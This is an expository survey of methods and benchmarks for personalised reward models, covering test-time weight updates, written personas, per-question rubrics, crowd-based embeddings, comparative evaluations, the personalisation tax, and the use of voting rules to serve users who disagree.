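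### Writing choices into temporary weights

*Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which uses the labels to change the reward model's weights directly. It changes one matrix, $W$, in every sixth layer. These temporary weights are specific to each user, and all users share the rest of the model.

For each of the user's comparisons, the model processes the chosen and rejected responses separately. At the last token of each, the layer produces a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. Call these lists $k_+$ and $k_-$. The update is

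$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_+ - k_-)^\top.$$

The vector $v$ comes from the final layer that produces the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. When the model later scores a new response with summary $k$, the updates from all the user's comparisons change the layer's output by

$$\eta\, v \sum_j (k_{j+} - k_{j-}) \cdot k.$$

The sum is positive if the new response is more similar to the responses the user chose than to those they rejected. The output then moves along $v$, which is meant to raise the reward. For example, suppose the chosen response has the summary (1, 0), the rejected one (0, 1) and the new one (0.8, 0.1). With $\eta = 0.5$, the output changes by $0.35v$. If the labels were swapped, it would change by $-0.35v$.

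The formula is explicit, so the system can compute the updates in one forward pass, without the slower backward pass that ordinary training needs. Since $v$ is the same for every comparison, the system needs to store only the summed differences for each layer, not a whole matrix.

Adding up the differences between chosen and rejected responses is closely related to logistic regression, whose first gradient step from zero weights does the same. MRM takes such a step on two scores, while P-TTT uses thousands of numbers from inside the model. Ordinary training on many users adjusts the rest of the model so that it produces summaries for which this step works well.

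For a simplified model with one adapted layer, the paper proves that swapping all the labels exactly reverses the history's effect on the reward gap, but this does not always reverse the prediction. If the unadapted model scores A 1 point above B and the history adds 0.4, swapping the labels reduces the gap from 1.4 to 0.6, so A still scores higher. In the label-swap test, P-TTT reversed 78% of its correct predictions.

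These are the test accuracies for the smaller model, with four comparisons from each user:

| Method | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Replacing the update rule with one designed for predicting the next word reduced accuracy on the two user types to 50.1%. Leaving the comparisons in the prompt as well made almost no difference, so the temporary weights seem to hold most of the useful information. P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the prompt, and at least six times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user.

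These results provide little evidence about people unlike the training users. The UltraFeedback-P test used the same two or four user types as training. Personal-LLM included 20 unseen users, but the reported accuracy combines them with 100 known ones. VPL scored only 50% with two types, although Poddar and colleagues had reported about 75%, so it may have underperformed here.

### Describing the user in words

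A language model can also turn a user's choices into a written description, which the user can read and another model can use. But the choices don't come with reasons, so the model has to guess why the user made them.

SynthesizeMe, the method from Ryan and colleagues, generates possible reasons and tests them in three steps:

1. A language model sees a prompt and two responses, with no information about the user. It explains which response the user might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this ten times on random samples of the user's comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
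2. The language model writes a persona from those explanations and choices.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the first step to find which of the user's past comparisons are most useful as examples.

The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language model that predicts the user's choices. Developers can also add them to a reward model's input and fine-tune that model.

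With so few choices, the test in the first step is weak. If a user has four choices left for testing, and all ten sets of explanations predict no better than chance and independently of each other, there is still a 48% chance that at least one set predicts all four correctly.

Ryan and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
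|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The examples produced the whole gain. However, a persona alone raised an 8B model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2% when Ryan and colleagues used persona-writing instructions they had optimised with the 70B model.

The benefit of examples may be compatible with the label-swap test, since this model is at least 70 times as large as the one used there and SynthesizeMe selects examples that help predict the user's other choices. Ryan and colleagues did not swap the labels, so their results do not show how much the model relied on them. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison, up to the 15 they tested.

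The personas are easy to read, but many are not specific to the user. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system. GPT-4o-mini judged that the 70B model's persona strongly matched its own user's statement 56% of the time, but it also found a match 46–47% of the time when the persona belonged to a random user. Many personas must therefore describe widely shared preferences, such as a liking for accuracy and structure.

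SynthesizeMe's prompts transfer well between models, which soft prompts cannot do. GPT-4o-mini predicted choices better when it used prompts written by a three-billion-parameter Llama model. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests on models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena.

A developer with enough data for fine-tuning may not need a persona. An ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.3 70B reached 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM with no information about the user. Adding SynthesizeMe's text to such models changed accuracy by amounts that could be due to chance.

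### Writing a new description for each question

A fixed persona also misses preferences that depend on the situation. Someone may want brief answers while driving and fuller ones in a relaxed conversation. *P-GenRM* trains a generative reward model, which writes an analysis before giving its scores. For every question, the model uses three of the user's past comparisons to write a persona for the current situation and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each response against those criteria. For one PRISM participant, the criteria included openness to several viewpoints (15% of the weight) for a question about moral responsibility, and creativity (10%) for a music recommendation.

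Training has three stages. The model first imitates analyses from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the chosen response higher than the rejected one, and for writing an analysis that covers preferences the user stated or another model inferred. The last stage gradually adds harder comparisons.

The system can also write several analyses for the same user and average their scores. It can combine these with scores based on the preferences of similar users, whom it finds by grouping people around 50 prototypes.

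| Eight-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one analysis | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| With 16 analyses and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| With 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Similar users can help to correct an estimate, but they are a poor substitute for the user's own choices. Adding 16 similar users to the 16 analyses reduced accuracy to 72.6% on Chatbot Arena. The method gives the similar users' average score as much weight as the user's own score, however many similar users there are, so including less similar people can easily make the estimate worse.

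Accuracy also depends on how many of the person's past comparisons are available. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. An ordinary reward model is therefore the better choice when there are only one or two.

The paper also tests P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from people who were not in the training data. Each reward model ranked six language models by how well their answers suited the users. The average correlation with a reference ranking was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. This difference is the smallest possible when ranking six models in each of three subject areas, so it is little evidence that P-GenRM adapts better to new people.

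Policies trained with P-GenRM's scores improved. Three language models rated how well responses suited the user, and the average rating for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5 after this training. The study did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model for comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain came from personalisation.

P-GenRM is more accurate than SynthesizeMe, but its analysis changes with every question, so users have no single description to check and correct. It also writes text before each score, which takes longer than computing a number directly. Its instructions also help without the training, raising o3's accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM. For a developer who wants text that users can edit, a persona with a few past choices is the simpler option, though a fine-tuned reward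 model will probably predict users' choices better.

### Learning from a crowd without identifiers

Most of these methods need training comparisons grouped by person. P3L, which Kalra and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has a version that needs only the new user's answers to be grouped. P3L personalises a reward model for simulated driving and robot control, then trains a policy on the rewards.

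P3L first learns an embedding $\phi$ for each recording of a robot's behaviour, without using any preferences. For every training comparison, it subtracts the rejected recording's embedding from the chosen one's. It then applies principal component analysis to these differences to find the directions along which they vary most.

Suppose half the crowd wants a robot arm to go left and half wants it to go right. The differences between chosen and rejected options then point left for some choices and right for others. Their average is near zero, so a single reward model learns no preference between left and right. But the differences vary widely along the left–right direction, which lets the method identify it. The method keeps both orientations of each direction, since users may want either.

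A new user then answers some questions. Each orientation $w_i$ gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the answers:

$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w_i \cdot d_j)\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $d_j$ is the chosen embedding minus the rejected one in answer $j$. If a user always chooses the option further left and each difference has a length of 2 along that direction, "left" gets a weight of 0.88 and "right" gets 0.12. If a direction is unrelated to the user's choices, its two orientations get similar weights and roughly cancel out.

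The formula averages over the answers, whereas Bayes' rule would add up their evidence. A user who always goes left therefore gets the same weights after three answers as after 300. This may help explain why P3L did about as well with few answers as with many in a task where a robot arm had four possible goals.

In that task, with 60 answers from each user, the anonymous version predicted 93.5% of choices correctly. It was about as accurate as the version of P3L trained on data that identifies who made each choice, and far more accurate than VPL, which also uses that information. The number of answers per user ranged from 15 to 250 across tasks. The anonymous version beat VPL on all six tasks, but by only three points on the simulated humanoid task, which had 250 answers per user.

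Kalra and colleagues also left one goal out of training and tested the method on a user who wanted that goal. They did this for each of four goals, and with 30 answers the anonymous version averaged 94%. VPL averaged 42%, but it scored 0% for one omitted goal and 100% for another, so it was probably not adapting to the new user's answers.

Better predictions did not always produce better policies. In a simulated kitchen with two possible tasks, the anonymous version of P3L predicted 90% of choices and VPL predicted 50%, but P3L's policies completed the user's preferred task 33% of the time and VPL's 36%. With four possible tasks, the success rates were 5% for P3L and 10% for VPL. When the training data identified who had made each choice, P3L's policies succeeded 83% of the time with two tasks and 66% with four.

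## Comparing the methods on the same data

Most results so far come from papers that introduced the method with the best score. Each team chose its own data, language model and comparison methods, so accuracies from different papers do not show which method is better. Several studies have run the methods side by side, but their results seem to conflict. In one, the best personalised reward model beats an ordinary one by 37 percentage points, while in another an ordinary reward model beats all three established personalised methods tested.

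### Eight reward models on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight reward models on P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM and Reddit TL;DR, using Llama-2-7B as the base model for training. Two of the eight treat all users alike: an existing reward model with no further training, and an ordinary one trained on everyone's choices. The others are a separate reward model for each user, the reward-model version of P-RLHF with its learned embeddings, VPL, GPO, a model that reads the user's identifier as text before the prompt, and a language model that reads three of the user's most relevant past comparisons. These are the accuracies with the most training data:

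| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Identifier as text | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Ordinary reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The user embedding came first on every dataset, and separate models came second on average. On P-SOUPS, where the simulated users hold opposite preferences, the embedding was 36 points ahead of the model that received the user's identifier as text. Both models had the user's identity, so a model needs numbers that training can adjust for each user as well as an identifier.

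On TL;DR, the embedding led the ordinary model by only four points. The existing reward model, which was not trained on data from these annotators, scored 65% and beat every method except the embedding. A majority vote would agree with each annotator 81–87% of the time, so a better shared model could gain far more than any of the personalised methods did.

The ranking also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 training comparisons from P-SOUPS, separate models scored 74% and the embedding 55%, but with 10,000 the embedding scored 83% and separate models 79%. The embedding did worse on the smaller set because these users have little in common and a shared model must first learn to tell them apart, although pooling data usually helps most when data are scarce. Even the smallest training sets averaged at least 125 comparisons per user, several times what a typical PRISM participant supplied.

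### Accuracy for the minority user

One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. Averages over all eight hide what happens to that user:

| Method | Average of eight users | Minority user | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| Identifier as text | 73% | 36% | 36% |
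| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% |
| VPL | 72% | 35% | 35% |
| Ordinary reward model | 72% | 35% | 35% |

The ordinary model learned the majority's preferences, so it was usually wrong about this user. Reversing all its predictions would have made it right 65% of the time, more often than the embedding was. A developer looking only at the average would choose the embedding, but would choose separate models if the worst-served user mattered most.

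GPO did best of all for the minority user but worse than chance for two others who mostly agree with the majority. VPL's accuracy matched the ordinary model's to the last published digit for all eight users, which is what posterior collapse would produce.

These figures come from a single simulated user, so their exact values mean little. A shared model could learn more from a minority of several hundred real people than from one person who disagrees with everyone else.

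### New users in the same study

Dong and colleagues also tested new Personal-LLM users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons:

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Ordinary reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the new user's choices | 71% | 73% | 72% |

GPO matched the 85% accuracy of a separate model trained on a new user's full dataset, using a tiny fraction of the data. Training the ordinary model further on the new user's choices made it slightly worse, and using a similar user's model barely helped.

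The test left out the embedding method, which needs a newly trained embedding for each new user. It also left out VPL, although VPL is designed to infer preferences from a few choices. GPO did well in the test, but on PRISM, which records real people's preferences, it did no better for unseen users than an ordinary reward model, as the previous section described.

### The personalisation tax

Fitting a reward model to one person could reduce its general ability or safety. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately for each user. They then tested the fine-tuned models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons in which one response is agreed to be better. On a safety item, for instance, the model should score a refusal above a response that gives harmful instructions.

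They report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. Their detailed results also include one shared model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, which changes how the tax looks:

| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, one shared model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
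| Personal-LLM, one shared model | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, one shared model | 87% | 83% | 95% |

The separate models lost accuracy. On P-SOUPS, they fell by 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. But the shared model lost more on every measure and every dataset, so personalisation can't be the main cause. The damage seems to come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, and it is worst where the users' labels contradict one another. On P-SOUPS, the shared model learned nothing useful about the users, with an accuracy of 49%, but training still overwrote some of its earlier abilities.

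A developer deciding whether to personalise should compare the personalised model with a shared model trained on the same choices. The tax in this study is negative by that comparison. The result covers only separately fine-tuned reward models, because Dong and colleagues did not run RewardBench on the embedding method, VPL or GPO. They also did not train any policies, so they did not measure how much less safe a chatbot trained with these reward models would become.

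### PersonalRewardBench

The users in PersonalRewardBench are real. Ryan and colleagues built it from the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data described earlier, and set aside half of the users for testing: 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Each personalised model receives some of a test user's comparisons and predicts the rest. These are the accuracies for Llama models with three and eight billion parameters:

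| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |

The ordinary model outperformed the personalised models throughout, but it was trained on much more data. Because it needs no user history, Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, with 23,025 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. They trained the personalised models on the filtered training users. Chatbot Arena has 23 such users, who averaged about ten comparisons each, so they supplied roughly 235 comparisons, about a hundredth of what the ordinary model received. The same estimate for PRISM gives 6,500 comparisons from 280 users, or about a seventh.

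The size of the ordinary model's lead fits this explanation. With the 3B model, the lead was 8 to 15 points on Chatbot Arena, where the imbalance was enormous, and 3 to 6 points on PRISM. Some of the lead would probably disappear if every method trained on the same data.

The Chatbot Arena results are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of about four to six points either way. The published percentages correspond to 284 test comparisons, about three for each test user. With the 3B model, the ordinary reward model was right on 196 of them and PAL on 172. If we treat the two results as independent, its lead over PAL could be from 1 to 16 points. The PRISM intervals are less than two points either way, so the smaller lead over VPL there, from 1 to 6 points, is about as certain.

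SynthesizeMe comes closest to a matched comparison. Ryan and colleagues trained the ordinary reward model with and without SynthesizeMe's text on the same unfiltered data, and adding the text hardly changed accuracy. The test is still imperfect, because only 4,169 of the 23,025 Chatbot Arena training comparisons came with any personal text, as most users had too little history to describe.

Ryan and colleagues recommend that a developer with thousands of comparisons from the right kind of conversation train an ordinary reward model on them before trying to personalise it, and this advice is sensible either way.

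### Scoring one user with another user's weights

A personalised model can beat an existing reward model simply because it has trained on the dataset in question. Its success then says nothing about individuals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated these two sources of improvement. They used weights on shared reward functions, as LoRe does, but split each user's weights into an average for the population and a personal deviation:

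$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u.$$

Setting the personal part of the model, $\delta_u$, to zero for every user after training leaves one reward model for everybody. Any fall in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributed. Another check is to predict one user's choices with weights fitted to a different, randomly chosen user.

On 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model was right 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the existing reward model it builds on. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's weights did. Looking only at people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new users, fitting a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting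 it to more data only brought accuracy back to the level without a deviation.

A weak method could also explain a null result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on preferences they had planted. With simulated users who disagreed on 37% of response pairs, personal weights were right 91% of the time and a single shared set 52%. They then gave half of the users in the PRISM data one preference and the other half its opposite. Personal weights were right 88% of the time and shared weights 57%. PRISM therefore contains enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong, simple preference.

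The dataset may be too small to reveal weak individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues' method also gives each person fixed weights on the output of a frozen model, so it could miss tastes that change with the topic. They therefore claim only that their method found no usable individual preferences, not that people have none.

They also ran LoRe itself, which scored about 61% on Community Alignment, three points below the existing reward model. It had memorised its training data, scoring 99.5% on those comparisons. On the simulated users, LoRe with one shared function was at chance, while their own method reached 89% with one because its weights can be negative. With two functions, LoRe matched it.

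While preparing this comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the rejected response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the format lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, linked their higher published accuracies to this problem. LoRe's reported ten-point gain on PRISM is therefore unreliable until someone repeats the experiment on corrected data.

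### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* is unrelated to the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and each with a rubric, a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the rubric and another that deliberately avoids it. A reward model is right when it scores the first answer higher, so the correct answer is determined by the rubric and not by a person choosing between the two.

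Human raters checked that the answers differ mainly in how well they suit the user. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for following the rubric, and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. But the chosen answers also had higher general quality, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones, so a model can often identify the chosen answer without any information about the user.

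Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The main test gave leading models no information about the user, so it could not show how well they use such information, though the paper presents the result as evidence that they struggle with personalisation. When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric, it was right 98–99% of the time. A perfect guess at the user's wishes could add at most the difference between these scores, which is more than 20 points. Some of the score without a rubric may reflect style, since a simple classifier that counted only common words such as "the" and "of" reached 61–65%.

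Giving models the user's earlier questions as raw text lowered their accuracy. Training a separate model to turn that history into a predicted rubric recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above its original level.

The benchmark also includes personalised reward models trained on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a written persona. Averaged over the three subject areas, the results were:

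| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

VPL was 12 to 15 points behind the ordinary reward model with the smaller language model, but about five points ahead with the larger one. A study that used only one of these models might have reached a confident but wrong conclusion about VPL.

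The names in the table are also misleading. Each person asked only one question, so there were no past choices to feed VPL's encoder or to fit PAL's weights. The researchers replaced those parts with networks that take a description of the user as input. The results therefore do not show how well either method learns from comparisons.

### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

A reward model's accuracy matters only if it leads to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* tested whether it does, using six general reward models. In one test, a small policy generated 16 answers to each question and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. In the other, each reward model provided the rewards for training the policy by reinforcement learning. A language model with access to the rubrics then scored the resulting answers.

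The evidence is much weaker than the paper's conclusion that accuracy on its benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a random ordering would match or exceed the first correlation about a third of the time and the second about a quarter of the time. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from ranking so few models.

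The best reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored highest on the benchmark, but the least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best answers in both tests. PersonalRewardBench was less predictive, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

Best-of-16 selection improved the policy with all six reward models. Reinforcement learning improved it most with the two best reward models but made it worse with two others. The training used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes this failure more likely. None of the six reward models received information about the user, so the experiment tests whether general reward models happen to satisfy people's rubrics.

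*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared a ranking model that adapts to the user with four general reward models, each picking from up to 64 candidate responses on nine datasets. With 64 candidates, the personalised ranker's picks were closest in wording to the reference text on all nine, by 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its picks improved as the number of candidates grew. On three datasets of short texts, the general models' picks mostly stayed level or got worse, since a larger pool contains more responses that score highly without matching the user's preferences. Similar wording is only a rough sign that a user would like the text, but this result is more direct evidence for personalised selection than a correlation over six general models.

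### The missing comparison with merging

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Ryan and colleagues tested model merging. They tested how well methods predict which of two given responses a person would choose, whereas a merged policy is normally used to write responses. Merging also usually needs named preference dimensions, which their datasets lack. It could still be tested on this data, because a merged policy can score existing responses through its DPO log-ratio, and the merging proportions can be estimated from a user's choices.

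Shen and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Besides the other ways of merging described earlier, they compared their Bayesian merge with a personal reward model and with written instructions. The reward model learned from the same choices and picked the best of eight responses from an equal merge. For the written instructions, a language model inferred a list of principles from the choices, and the developer put it in the prompt. The table gives the merge's win rates after 100 and then 500 choices from each simulated user:

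| Alternative | Radiology | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward model, best of eight | 83%, 85% | 68%, 69% | 57%, 67% |
| Principles in the starting model's prompt | 64%, 73% | 50%, 60% | 52%, 61% |
| Principles in the equal merge's prompt | 74%, 89% | 48%, 60% | 44%, 53% |

Merging beat the reward model in every case. But the reward model could only choose among eight responses, and it was trained on one user's choices alone. A reward model with user embeddings might have done better.

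Written principles did surprisingly well after 100 choices. In the starting model's prompt, they roughly matched merging on captions and stories without first training 16 or 21 adapters. Principles in the equal merge's prompt beat the Bayesian merge on stories, but an equal merge needs all the adapters. Merging did better than principles with 500 choices, but few real users will supply that many. The study does not include user embeddings or a latent variable, so it doesn't show how merging compares with either.

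### Why the studies disagree

Conflicting results are common in this field. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* contrasts the gains that LoRe and reward factorisation reported with work by Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found that models without personalisation often do as well or better. The studies above differ in ways that explain much of the conflict:

| Data | Users tested | Comparisons per user | Ordinary | Best personalised |
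|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (Dong) | 6 simulated, seen in training | Thousands | 49% | 86%, embedding |
| Reddit TL;DR (Dong) | 5 people, seen in training | Thousands | 64% | 68%, embedding |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla) | 200 people, seen in training | Median 225 | 67% | 67%, weights |
| Chatbot Arena, 3B (Ryan) | 89 people, unseen | Median 7 | 69% | 61%, PAL |
| PRISM, 3B (Ryan) | 378 people, unseen | Median 22 | 62% | 58%, VPL |

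The only large gain came with simulated users, who follow fixed rules that often conflict from one user to the next. Real people agree with one another more and are less consistent in their own choices. The amount of data per person also matters, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the Community Alignment annotators supplied far more comparisons than most users ever would and their personal weights still gave no improvement.

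The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In Eldagla and colleagues' Community Alignment test, the personalised model beat the existing reward model by three points, but the shared part of their model did just as well on its own, so the gain is not evidence that personalisation helped. Ryan and colleagues' comparison favoured the ordinary model, which trained on far more data than its rivals.

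Results also vary with who runs the experiment. Poddar and colleagues found VPL 25 to 29 points better than an ordinary reward model on UltraFeedback-P with two user types. In tests by Kim and Kim and in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the advantage was less than half a point. Dong and colleagues reported 85% for GPO on Personal-LLM, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* reported about 50%, using much smaller language models and only four comparisons per user. In the same study, swap-guided preference learning, which was designed to repair VPL, scored within three points of an ordinary reward model on all three datasets. Versions of the datasets differ between papers. Researchers also usually know how to get the best from their own method, so its score is often too low in rivals' papers and may be too high in their own.

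### A checklist for a fair test

- Give every method the same training comparisons and the same starting model, and spend equal effort on tuning each one.
- Include an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset, as well as a separate model for each user where there is enough data.
- Predict each user's choices with another user's embedding or weights. If accuracy does not fall, the model has not learned anything about individuals.
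- Plant a known preference in the data, to check that the method could find one of that strength.
- Swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history and count how many predictions change.
- Format both responses identically, and see how well a classifier can do from punctuation and common words alone.
- Report seen and unseen users separately, and state how many comparisons each one supplied.
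- Report accuracy for every user or group, including the worst-served, alongside the average.
- Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users, because one person's choices are not independent of each other.
- Repeat the test with at least two language models and several training runs.
- Measure safety and reasoning before and after training, for the shared model as well as the personalised one.
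- Use the reward model to select responses or train a policy, then ask the people whose choices it learned from to judge the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

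## Judging whether personal rewards serve people who disagree

A system can predict every user's choices correctly and still leave open what it should do when those users disagree about politics or morals. Pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ, covers several goals. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

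- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a given perspective, such as a value or a school of thought.
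- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* applies Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton response describes all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility gives answers consistent with that priority. A distributional model, asked many times, gives the three positions in the same proportions as the residents.

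Sorensen and colleagues see drawbacks in each approach. An Overton response can create false balance if the range of reasonable answers is poorly chosen. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions if they are common, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

### Which sense personal rewards serve

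*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalised reward models as a form of steerable pluralism. Merging policies for named dimensions fits the definition most closely, because the user states which qualities to follow and anyone can check whether a response has them. With embeddings, latent variables and weights on discovered functions, the system instead infers what a person wants and steers towards that, so only that person can say whether it succeeded.

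A system that is accurate for some individuals may still not represent the population, since those individuals may all come from one part of it. A system can also match the population overall while being wrong about the individuals or groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50%.

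Personal reward models could help with the other two senses. A system could match a population by picking a random person from a representative sample and giving the response that their reward model ranks highest. It could cover the reasonable views by combining many people's top responses in one answer. But a reward model predicts which response someone would like to read, and that response may differ from their own opinion. For example, a keen supporter of car-free streets may still prefer a balanced answer.

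### Questions that need one answer

A city can adopt only one policy, even if a chatbot tailors its explanations to each resident. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) mentions similar cases, such as moderating an online community or allocating donated organs. In these cases, personal reward models rank the options for each person, but someone still has to choose a rule for combining the rankings.

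The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose eleven residents rank the three options as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Broad expansion | Exemptions | No change |
| 4 | No change | Exemptions | Broad expansion |
| 2 | Exemptions | No change | Broad expansion |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so broad expansion wins with five votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, exemptions, and transfers its two votes to no change, which then wins six to five. Copeland's method counts head-to-head victories, so exemptions wins by beating broad expansion six to five and no change seven to four. Exemptions also wins under Borda count.

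*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* relates this difficulty to Arrow's impossibility theorem. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The position paper acknowledges that the theorem does not transfer directly to ordinary RLHF, which fits a continuous reward. The theorem applies more directly when personal reward models each rank the same list of responses.

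### Personal reward models as jurors

Freedman's adaptive pluralistic alignment (APA) uses personal reward models as a jury and makes the voting rule an explicit choice. It has three stages:

1. The developer learns shared reward functions and a list of weights for each person, as in LoRe but with negative weights allowed.
2. For each question, a language model writes a varied set of responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one that the system gives.
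3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original comparisons. The developer keeps the reward functions fixed, fits the newcomers' weights by logistic regression and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The third stage is meant to prevent value lock-in, in which an AI system keeps applying old values after society has changed. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had built AI and given it the values of their time.

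Voting avoids the problem of rewards on different scales. Multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten leaves their ranking, and therefore their vote, unchanged. But a ranking doesn't record how much someone cares, so in the earlier admissions chatbot example, the few applicants who badly need advice about the Pell Grant could still lose the vote.

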